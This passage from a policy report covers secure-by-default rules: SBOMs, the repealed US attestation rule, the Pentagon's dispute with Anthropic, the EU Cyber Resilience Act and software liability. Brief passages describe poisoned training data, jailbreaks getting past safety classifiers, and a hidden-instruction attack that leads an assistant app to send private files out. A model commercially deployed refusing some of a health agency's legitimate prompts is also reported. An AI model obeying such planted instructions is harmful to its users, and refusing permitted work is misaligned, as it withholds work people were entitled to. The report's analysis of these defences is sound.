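Better drafting would fix some of these problems. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit each company's place in the supply chain, and come with public evidence, such as a report after six months. One goal in CISA's pledge already nearly meets this standard. Within a year, a signer must publish a policy in which it allows outsiders to test its products, promises not to sue people who follow the policy in good faith, and gives them a clear way to report flaws. Anyone can check whether the policy exists and read what it permits. The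 MFA goal could have been just as clear if CISA had asked every signer for the share of administrators, across all its products, who had MFA on the day it signed and a year later.

An outside assessor would then need a common standard for that evidence. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the industry group SAFECode have published a guide that links secure-by-design principles to evidence that assessors can examine. The guide could be a starting point, but a pledge would still have to name the assessor and give it access.

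Defaults are among the easier things to check. An outsider with an ordinary account can see whether new customers have to set up MFA, or whether a hosted model blocks a known set of harmful requests by default, but can learn almost nothing about how well a company guards its model weights. An ordinary account also shows only what ordinary customers get. An assessor would need the company's own records to find out how many customers have the protection switched off, and why, and no signer of these pledges has to provide them.

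## Government purchasing rules: attestations, software bills of materials and AI contracts

A government can refuse to buy from a company that won't supply such records. From September 2022 the US government required its software suppliers to sign an attestation, a statement that they followed certain security practices. It also let agencies ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside a product. In January 2026 it withdrew the general requirement. By then the Pentagon was using its buying power to press an AI company to drop restrictions on how the military could use its model.

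### The attestation rule and its repeal

The rule grew out of the SolarWinds breach of 2020. Attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and customers, including federal agencies, installed it like any other update. In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order directing agencies to consider how suppliers develop software when buying it. The order also called for a definition of what an SBOM must contain, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published that July.

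The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into a purchasing condition. Its memo M-22-18 required every agency to obtain an attestation from software producers that they followed federal guidance on secure development. Inside Government Contracts, a law blog, explains that "software" included operating systems, cloud services and products with software inside them. A second memo, M-23-16, clarified that only the producer of the finished product had to sign. If a producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product. OMB and CISA released the standard form in March 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes it as a standardised way to evaluate suppliers after SolarWinds. Throughout, each agency could decide whether to require SBOMs.

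The form was required for less than two years. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by OMB's director on 23 January 2026, withdrew both memos. Vought called the processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing their own requirements, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies to match their risks. They may keep using the form and may write SBOMs into contracts, but Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* describes these as now discretionary resources.

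SAFECode, the software industry group, disagreed about the burden. It wrote that it had not found attestation "especially burdensome", since any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and only had to say so. Its main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. It also expects the repeal to create work, because one signed form used to be valid for the whole government, but now each agency may ask a vendor different questions. Agencies will also have to use scarce expertise to write those questions.

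SAFECode is probably right about mature vendors, but the form was easiest for them. A small company without a documented process may have found it much harder. As with CISA's pledge, mature vendors had little to change, so any benefit would have come from weaker vendors that improved in order to sign or lost federal business because they couldn't.

Neither side offers numbers on the "unproven" claim. Vought's memo does not say what the forms cost, how many agencies asked for SBOMs, or what agencies did with the forms or the SBOMs. OMB's files could help, because agencies had to apply to OMB whenever a producer could not attest. A count of those producers, and of how many signed later, would give some idea of whether the rule changed anyone's behaviour.

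Even with perfect enforcement, a buyer would have learned little about a product's defaults from the attestation, since the form mostly dealt with how a vendor builds its software. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled plans to develop the framework further but left the form in place. Because the duty to collect the form rested on OMB memos and not on a statute, a new OMB director was then able to end it with a two-page memo. Ending that duty also took away most of the force of Spring's 2024 proposal to add generative AI practices to the form.

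### What an SBOM shows

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026, is the latest official list of what an SBOM should contain at a minimum. It has 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool, and the other eight describe each component.

Suppose a clinic buys a booking program called ClinicBook. It contains a web server called PageServer, which in turn contains LogWriter, a small library that records errors. (All three are invented.) The component part of the SBOM might look like this:

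| Field | Program | Web server | Error recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | ClinicBook | PageServer | LogWriter |
| Producer | Clinic Software Ltd | PageServer Project | Unknown |
| Version | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Identifier | pkg:generic/clinicbook@4.2 | pkg:generic/pageserver@2.8 | pkg:generic/logwriter@1.3 |
| Licence | Proprietary | Apache-2.0 | MIT |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | Unknown |
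| Hash value | 9c41… | 07be… | Unknown |
| Depends on | PageServer 2.8 | LogWriter 1.3 | Nothing |

A hash is a string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the string no longer matches, so the clinic can check that it received the component on the list. The vendor should write "unknown" where it lacks information and state separately when it is withholding information it has. Under the 2021 version, an SBOM could stop at the top level, with PageServer. Under the new version, it should also list components inside other components, such as LogWriter.

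Suppose researchers announce that LogWriter 1.3 lets an outsider take over any machine that runs it. Nobody at the clinic has heard of LogWriter, but the clinic's security software searches the SBOMs of the clinic's programs and finds LogWriter 1.3 inside ClinicBook. The clinic can then ask the vendor for a patch and take ClinicBook offline until the patch arrives. Or the vendor may publish a machine-readable notice that ClinicBook never uses the faulty part of LogWriter, in which case the clinic needs to do neither. Without an SBOM, the clinic would have to ask each supplier or wait to hear from them.

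An SBOM doesn't change a product's default settings. ClinicBook could have the same SBOM whether it ships with MFA on or off. An SBOM may include configuration files, but the minimum elements don't require them. CISA writes that "an SBOM alone is data". The data protect only customers who have the tools to read them and the staff to act on them, and secure defaults are supposed to spare customers that work. An SBOM may still put some pressure on vendors, because a buyer can see before signing that a product contains a component with well-known flaws.

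### How accurate SBOMs are

The clinic's search works only if the list is right. According to CISA, if an SBOM does not list a component, a customer should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in that component does not affect them. Recent studies suggest that this conclusion is often unsafe.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three widely used SBOM generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects and checked the results against each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of everything the project uses. The tools listed substantially different components. Without a lockfile the differences were even larger, and some tools produced an empty SBOM. None of them ever filled in the supplier's name, a mandatory field. People were unsure whether a distributor counted as a supplier, so CISA has since renamed the field "component producer", which may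 help a little.

An SBOM's details about components are less reliable than its list of names. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested generators on Python projects whose true contents the researchers knew. The tools were moderately good at finding packages, but gh-sbom got the version right only 66.6% of the time, and most of the others did much worse. Version errors matter because a clinic whose SBOM wrongly lists LogWriter 1.4 would think it already had the patch. *sbom-unifier* (2026) notes that no single tool fills in all the fields of SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, and that tools leave even some required fields blank.

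SBOM generators can also miss manually installed software, because they tend to look for the records that automatic installers leave behind. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis by Kawaguchi and colleagues of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. Of these images, 51% contained at least one manually installed package, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. The tools also missed 22.7% of the packages that ran, some of which had known flaws.

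Customers then need a second tool to match the list against known flaws, and these tools disagree too. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a large comparison by O'Donoghue and colleagues in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype 43,553. This sevenfold gap means that Trivy's users are investigating many false alarms, Grype's users are missing many real flaws, or both, but the totals alone don't show which.

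CISA is more optimistic. It removed the 2021 version's allowance for mistakes on the grounds that SBOM data had improved enough for recipients to expect accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with studies from the same year, at least for the tools they tested. But a vendor that generates an SBOM while building its product has more information than a researcher scanning someone else's project. One of the new fields records whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build, so a buyer could insist on one made during it.

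An incomplete SBOM is still useful, because if the clinic finds LogWriter on the list, it can act at once. But the clinic shouldn't assume the software is free of LogWriter just because the list omits it.

CISA's minimum elements don't require anyone to produce an SBOM, but some other rules do. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the regulator an SBOM when they apply to sell a new device. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in a product's technical documentation. Companies that want to work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need detailed bills of materials covering their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

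### Bills of materials for AI

CISA's minimum elements for an SBOM also apply to AI products, but the agency accepts that they omit useful information, such as the details in "model cards" and "data cards", which describe a model or a dataset. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published separate guidance on the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI.

For the clinic's chatbot, an AI bill of materials could name the base model and its version, the datasets the vendor used for further training, the safety classifier, and the software that connects the chatbot to the booking system. If someone later discovered that an attacker had poisoned one of those datasets, the clinic could find out within minutes whether its chatbot was affected, just as it did with LogWriter. It could also see when two chatbots from different vendors depend on the same base model and so may share its weaknesses.

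The comparison with LogWriter does not extend to behaviour. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, so every copy of that version has it. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can work it out from a list of ingredients. Two vendors could start from the same base model and data, train differently, and end up with chatbots that refuse different requests. Even if the clinic knows that its chatbot was trained on a poisoned dataset, it has to test the chatbot to find out whether the poisoned data affected it. Similarly, an entry for a safety classifier would show that the product has one, but not how much it blocks or how easily a jailbreak gets past it.

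When the clinic uses a hosted model, it never receives the weights, so it can't check them against a hash and has to trust the provider about which model is running. Providers can also change a hosted model at any time. CISA warns that cloud software in general changes so often that sending out a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both providers and customers. Vought's memo recommends that contracts for cloud services require an SBOM of the live system on request, which would also suit hosted models.

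A buyer who cares about defaults would also want to know whether each safeguard is on at delivery and who can turn it off. The buyer could ask for this information in the contract and check much of it by sending the model test requests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the examples so far, the government wanted more security than vendors would otherwise provide, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

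Anthropic protects the commercial version of its AI model, Claude, by training it to behave well, running safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a version with fewer protections, called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon permitted activities including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

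Those two prohibitions existed only as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The dispute was therefore about those terms rather than a filter or other setting.

An earlier incident did involve a default. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so the agency could use the model for its work, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Providers should handle approval-only settings this way, by making exceptions for legitimate users.

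The Pentagon did not want exceptions that depended on Anthropic's approval. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

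Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

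The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on practical grounds that the military cannot plan properly around a critical system if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported.

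Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it was not second-guessing military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

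If the Pentagon really doesn't want to do either thing, the prohibitions would hardly restrict it. The disagreement matters when the law permits something that Anthropic would call mass surveillance, or when the two sides disagree about how much human involvement is enough. Anthropic wanted its contract to settle those cases, while the Pentagon wanted to decide them itself.

CISA's "loosening guide" approach, which leaves the final decision to the customer, seems to favour the Pentagon. The approach works well when the customer bears the risk. Here, much of the risk would fall on people outside the contract, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near a target, so the buyer's consent is a weaker reason to loosen a limit than it would be for a password rule. But that doesn't make a vendor the right body to protect them. Congress could set the same limits by law, which would bind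 every vendor and the Pentagon itself.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two supply chain laws, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found little sign that officials feared sabotage. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by even a week.

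The Washington, D.C. case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The appeals court there declined to suspend the designation in April, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk covered by the law. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law therefore stands, even though Lin ruled the much broader ban unlawful.

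On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

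A win for Anthropic would not restore its contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and the ruling does not stop the government from lawfully ending its contracts with the company. The Pentagon can keep requiring "any lawful use" and buy from companies that accept it. At the February meeting, Hegseth said many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

An agency has good reason to demand MFA or an accurate SBOM, because both protect it. It has much less reason to demand limits on its own use of a model, and a large enough buyer can get such limits removed. Purchasing rules are therefore better suited to safeguards against outsiders, such as narrow tool permissions for an agency's AI agents, than to restrictions on the agency itself.

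## Secure defaults required by product law in Britain and the European Union

A purchasing rule protects only the agency that makes it, and only until the agency drops it. Product law applies to every sale in a market, so it also protects people who have no power to negotiate. The first laws of this kind covered one setting, the factory password. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the whole configuration of most connected products, including some AI products.

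### The ban on shared passwords

In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of factory usernames and passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock other people's websites offline. Most owners never noticed, so they had little reason to pay more for safer devices, and manufacturers had little reason to build them.

California's connected-device law, in force since January 2020, requires makers to give devices reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, its login counts as reasonable when each unit has its own password or the owner has to create new credentials before first use. This is a safe harbour rather than a ban on shared passwords, but a maker would struggle to defend one as reasonable. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers enforce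 the law, and device owners cannot sue under it. The law sets no fine of its own, so prosecutors would probably have to use the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Since 29 April 2024, British law has required every password on a consumer connected device to be unique to the unit or chosen by the user, which a voluntary code first asked for in 2018. Manufacturers can't number the unique passwords in sequence or base them on public information. They must also tell people how to report security flaws and how long they will supply updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can stop sales, order recalls, and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A continuing breach can cost another £20,000 a day.

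This rule is unusually easy to test. An inspector can buy two units of the same camera and compare their default passwords. If they match, the maker has broken the rule, and the inspector can establish this without seeing the source code, getting the maker's cooperation or judging how much risk is acceptable. Two different passwords don't prove compliance, because the maker may have generated them by a pattern that an attacker could guess, but a larger sample would usually reveal the pattern.

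There is much less evidence on what the laws have achieved. Public information on enforcement is sparse, and no count of infected devices isolates the effect of either law. Such a count would be hard to interpret because old devices stay in use for years and malware also spreads through unpatched flaws. There is also no clean comparison group, because makers often sell the same model everywhere, and a camera redesigned for California may protect a buyer in Brazil. In new devices, the rule very likely closes the route that Mirai used, but it is unknown how many makers would have closed it anyway.

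Neither the British law nor the EU law has much to do with AI models. A smart speaker with an AI assistant must meet the British password rule, but the rule does not cover how the assistant behaves.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware or software that connects, even indirectly, to a device or network. Baby monitors, phone apps and operating systems all count. Legislators said the Act was needed because makers sell products with widespread flaws and patch them inconsistently, and because buyers lack the information to choose secure ones. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. The Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, so it would not apply to a purely military version of an AI model.

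The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" but doesn't list the settings. Each maker must choose them based on a risk assessment that considers what the product is for and how people can be expected to use it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give two examples. The maker of a cryptographic library might have to disable outdated algorithms, and the maker of a microcontroller might have to ship it with its network connections disabled. A maker that concludes the requirement does not apply to its product must explain why in its technical documentation.

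That flexibility lets one rule cover toys and industrial robots, but it makes the rule much harder to test than a password ban. An inspector who finds remote access switched on has to read the maker's risk assessment and decide whether the choice was sound. But makers can't base the acceptable level of risk on their own tolerance for it, their commercial strategy or the cost of a fix, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance.

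Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state, which helps someone who buys a used device or suspects that an intruder has changed its settings. Otherwise, the duty covers only the product's settings at delivery, which may be changed later. For example, if a microcontroller is delivered with its network connections turned off, a company that builds it into its own product may turn them on, and the Commission would hold the microcontroller's maker responsible only for the settings it delivered.

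Business customers can agree to a less secure configuration only for a tailor-made product. Under the Commission's narrow interpretation of this exception, software written for one company's closed network could qualify, but a customer-management platform sold to many businesses with small adjustments for each would not. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duty by putting a waiver in its standard contract. An AI company that offered an app with weaker security settings to every vetted customer probably wouldn't qualify either, because the product would be much the same for all of them.

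Makers must deliver products with automatic security updates turned on where they make sense, with a clear and easy way to opt out and an option to postpone them. The Act exempts from this requirement components meant for other products, as well as equipment for professional networks where a sudden update could interrupt work. If a user turns updates off and then suffers an attack, the maker is not responsible under the Act for the missing patch. Makers must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

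The SBOM required by the Act needs to cover only the top-level components, so it can be less detailed than the one described in CISA's 2026 minimum elements. The SBOM for ClinicBook, the invented booking program, would have to list the web server but could omit the error recorder inside it. Makers don't have to publish their SBOMs, although authorities can ask to see them. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), SBOMs under the Act are only for handling vulnerabilities.

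### Who checks and what a breach costs

A maker shows that it has met the requirements by putting the CE mark on its product, as it would on a toy or a kettle. How much outside checking comes first depends on the kind of product. CMS, another law firm, describes three tiers, and the Act splits the middle one into two classes:

| Tier | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, photo editors, most phone apps | The maker |
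| Important, class I | Web browsers, password managers, operating systems, home routers | The maker, if it fully applies an approved standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body, or a certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart meters | The same as class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

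Orrick explains that only a product's core function determines its tier. An ordinary chatbot app isn't on the list of important products, so its maker could assess it without a third party, however capable the model. Smart-home voice assistants are on the list. A web browser with a built-in AI agent would probably be on it too, but only because it is a browser. The tiers are based on conventional security risks and don't account for how powerful a model is.

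A maker that breaks the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €250 million. National authorities enforce the Act and can have a product taken off the market. According to Freshfields, they can open a case on their own initiative, after a consumer complaint, or on information from the Commission or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they have broad rights to see a maker's technical documentation.

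The system was still incomplete in mid-2026. Countries had until the end of the year to approve enough outside assessors. Work on the standards was progressing, but the Commission was still reviewing the draft on general principles and risk management for the third time. Participants in the June meeting expected competition for assessors to intensify, since some makers of ordinary products may choose an outside check. Any delay matters most to class I makers, because they cannot assess themselves without a finished standard or scheme.

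### Reporting since September 2026

Most of the Act, including the default-setting duty, applies from 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether it changes settings or reduces harm. Makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable. A maker that learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its router has to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, such as a break-in that corrupts the maker's updates, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

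A single submission goes to both the relevant national response teams and ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was live by 14 September. The launch was on schedule, but there seems to be no public count of submissions yet. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that compared the final guidance with the draft, notes that makers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product. They don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September. They have to report a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product.

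These reports might eventually provide evidence about defaults. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a dangerous factory setting arguably fits that description. If ENISA recorded how often attackers got in through an unchanged default setting, it could compare products sold before and after December 2027. The comparison would need care, because makers may get better at noticing attacks.

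### Which AI products the Act reaches

The Act has no separate category for AI models, so whether it covers a model depends on how the company supplies it. The Commission's July 2026 guidance, which is not legally binding, treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a phone app is therefore a product, but a web application that people reach only through a browser normally isn't.

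| How people get the model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An installed app with the model inside it | Yes, if the supply is commercial |
| An installed app that calls the maker's own model on a server | Yes, including the server processing that the app needs |
| An installed app that calls another company's hosted model | Yes for the app; generally no for the hosted model |
| A chatbot used only through a browser | Generally no |
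| Hosted access sold directly to developers | Generally no |
| A bare file of weights | Unclear; a literal reading suggests no |
| Free and open-source software that nobody monetises | Not as a product; lighter duties for some organisations behind it |

The second row covers many of the best-known AI products. An app's "remote data processing" counts as part of the product if the maker designed the remote software, or had it designed, and the app couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The European Union's example is a mobile app that needs a programming interface run by the app's maker. A chatbot app from the company that developed the model fits that description closely. The company could offer the same model on a website and fall outside the Act. The risk to the user might be nearly identical, so this boundary has more to do with the history of product law than with safety.

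Suppose the clinic's chatbot is an app that patients install, and its maker rents a hosted model from a large provider. The app's maker must secure the app and address the risks of depending on the model. But the provider did not design the model for the app's maker or under that company's responsibility, so the Act generally doesn't impose product duties on the provider. The provider might have far more control over how the model behaves than the small company that has to put the CE mark on the app.

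A separate EU law, the 2022 network security directive known as NIS2, covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers. It requires them to manage their organisations' security risks, but it doesn't contain the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to supply each product in a secure default configuration. The AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models, including hosted ones.

Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that code can mean instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions in a programming language. Weights are numbers that code uses in its calculations, so a file containing only weights arguably contains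 no software.

The same draft, however, treated a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product, because the printer can't work without them. A regulator could reason the same way about model weights and the program a company supplies to run them. The literal reading is probably right for a bare file, and the single-product reading for a package that a customer can install and use. Neither reading is settled law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

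Even if a weights file is a product, its publisher would have to secure only the version it delivers. Orrick notes that anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product becomes the manufacturer of a new one, so someone who removes the protections and sells the result could qualify. A person who removes them for private use sells nothing, so the Act gives authorities no manufacturer to pursue.

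Some AI products also count as high-risk under the AI Act, such as software that ranks job applicants. Both laws apply if an employer installs that software, but normally only the AI Act applies if the employer uses it only through a browser. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and whose maker declares that it does, is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the AI Act's assessment procedure generally applies and that its assessors check both sets of security rules, so the product isn't inspected twice. For important and critical products, however, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity part if the AI Act would let the maker assess its own product but the Cyber Resilience Act would not.

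The July guidance left other questions about the overlap for later. In June the Commission was working with its AI Office on a separate document about security requirements, assessment and incident reporting, and tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026.

### Security settings and misuse filters

The Act is about cybersecurity, so when it covers an AI product, its default-setting duty fits the protections that keep attackers from turning the product against its user, not every AI safeguard. For example, if an assistant app can read files and run commands on a laptop, an attacker could hide instructions in a document that get the app to send private files elsewhere. A maker that took this risk seriously would probably ship the app with command-running off, much like the microcontroller with its network connections disabled. A reset would then have to restore that setting.

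The duty to ship products with a secure configuration probably doesn't require misuse filters, such as one that blocks weapons instructions, because these filters protect other people from the user. One requirement in the Act does protect outsiders, since products must minimise their negative effect on the availability of services provided by other devices and networks. That requirement suits cases such as a hijacked camera flooding a website with traffic, but it would be difficult to extend to everything a user might do with a chatbot's answers.

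On matters that the Act covers, national governments can't impose extra cybersecurity conditions on the sale of a product, although they may set additional requirements for products they buy themselves. A country could therefore demand stricter agent settings for its own ministries but not for every app on sale. A rule about weapons instructions might fall outside this restriction because it isn't a cybersecurity requirement.

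### Objections from small firms and open-source developers

Open-source developers feared that the original proposal would make them legally responsible for other people's products. The Python Software Foundation, which distributes software that companies worldwide build on, warned in 2023 that it could become liable for code it gives away. Such organisations have no customers to charge for compliance and often don't know who uses their work.

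Legislators responded by tying the main duties to commercial supply. Contributors who don't control a project aren't responsible for it, and hosting other people's code in a public repository does not by itself count as selling it. The final Act created "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that keep an important project going, which have lighter duties, including some reporting, and can't be fined. In the July guidance, the Commission added that asking for donations isn't normally commercial, even if they exceed costs, unless they are in effect a price for access.

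To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must share the source code publicly under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict who may use them or for what, so their publishers may not qualify. A developer that gives its software away can still lose the exemption, for example by using the software to make money from other services. If a company sells one version of qualifying software and gives a nearly identical one away, it has only a steward's duties for the free version.

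Small businesses object mainly to the fixed cost of compliance. A ten-person company has to write a risk assessment and support its product for years, as a large one does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the smallest firms simpler paperwork and spares them fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but it still requires them to ship products with secure defaults. That seems right, because a camera from a tiny company is as useful to an attacker as one from a large company.

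The European Commission has mostly responded with advice. Its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes guidance with 67 practical examples and flowcharts, aimed particularly at smaller firms. Manufacturers can reuse risk assessments for similar products, and after a substantial modification they need not retest the parts it didn't affect. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes that made routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate work. That work could have discouraged manufacturers from issuing the patches the Act was meant to encourage.

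Those changes help companies that already have staff to read the guidance. ENISA surveyed smaller firms in early 2026 and found that company size was the most consistent factor in how mature their preparations were. The firms were weakest at responding to incidents and looking after products over their lifetime. Reporting was the first duty to take effect. Participants at the Commission's June meeting asked for templates and working tools instead of more general guidelines.

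## Liability of software and AI vendors

A fine under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the state, not to the people harmed by an insecure product. Liability law can make the vendor compensate those people, and the prospect of paying may persuade vendors to ship safer default settings. American software vendors have so far faced little risk of liability. The EU is about to make it easier for injured people to claim compensation for defective software and AI, and families in the United States have begun suing chatbot companies on similar grounds.

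### Why US vendors rarely pay

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers, and crashed machines around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. According to 2LT, the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million passengers and cost Delta $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on nine counts, including breach of contract, gross negligence and strict liability for a defective product.

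The first obstacle for a customer in Delta's position is the contract, because software licences usually limit what the vendor owes if the product fails. CrowdStrike relies on June 2022 terms that cap its liability and exclude indirect losses. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* puts the cap in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be at most 2% of Delta's $500 million net loss.

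The economic loss rule also limits customers' negligence claims. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that Americans have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but no general duty to avoid accidentally causing them purely financial loss. A patient hurt by a bug in a pacemaker can therefore sue for negligence, while an airline grounded by a bug mostly has to rely on its contract. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe applied the rule to Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike in May 2025, reasoning that both were sophisticated businesses that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

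Ellerbe did let Delta pursue claims of computer trespass and gross negligence, which is a much worse lapse than ordinary carelessness. Transportation Today described the ruling as gutting the lawsuit, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of it. Whether the surviving claims allow Delta to recover more than the liability cap matters more than how many survived. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract protect a company from its own gross negligence, so the gross negligence claim could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose or to recover a few million. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. There seems to be no public report of a trial, a settlement or a later ruling on those claims.

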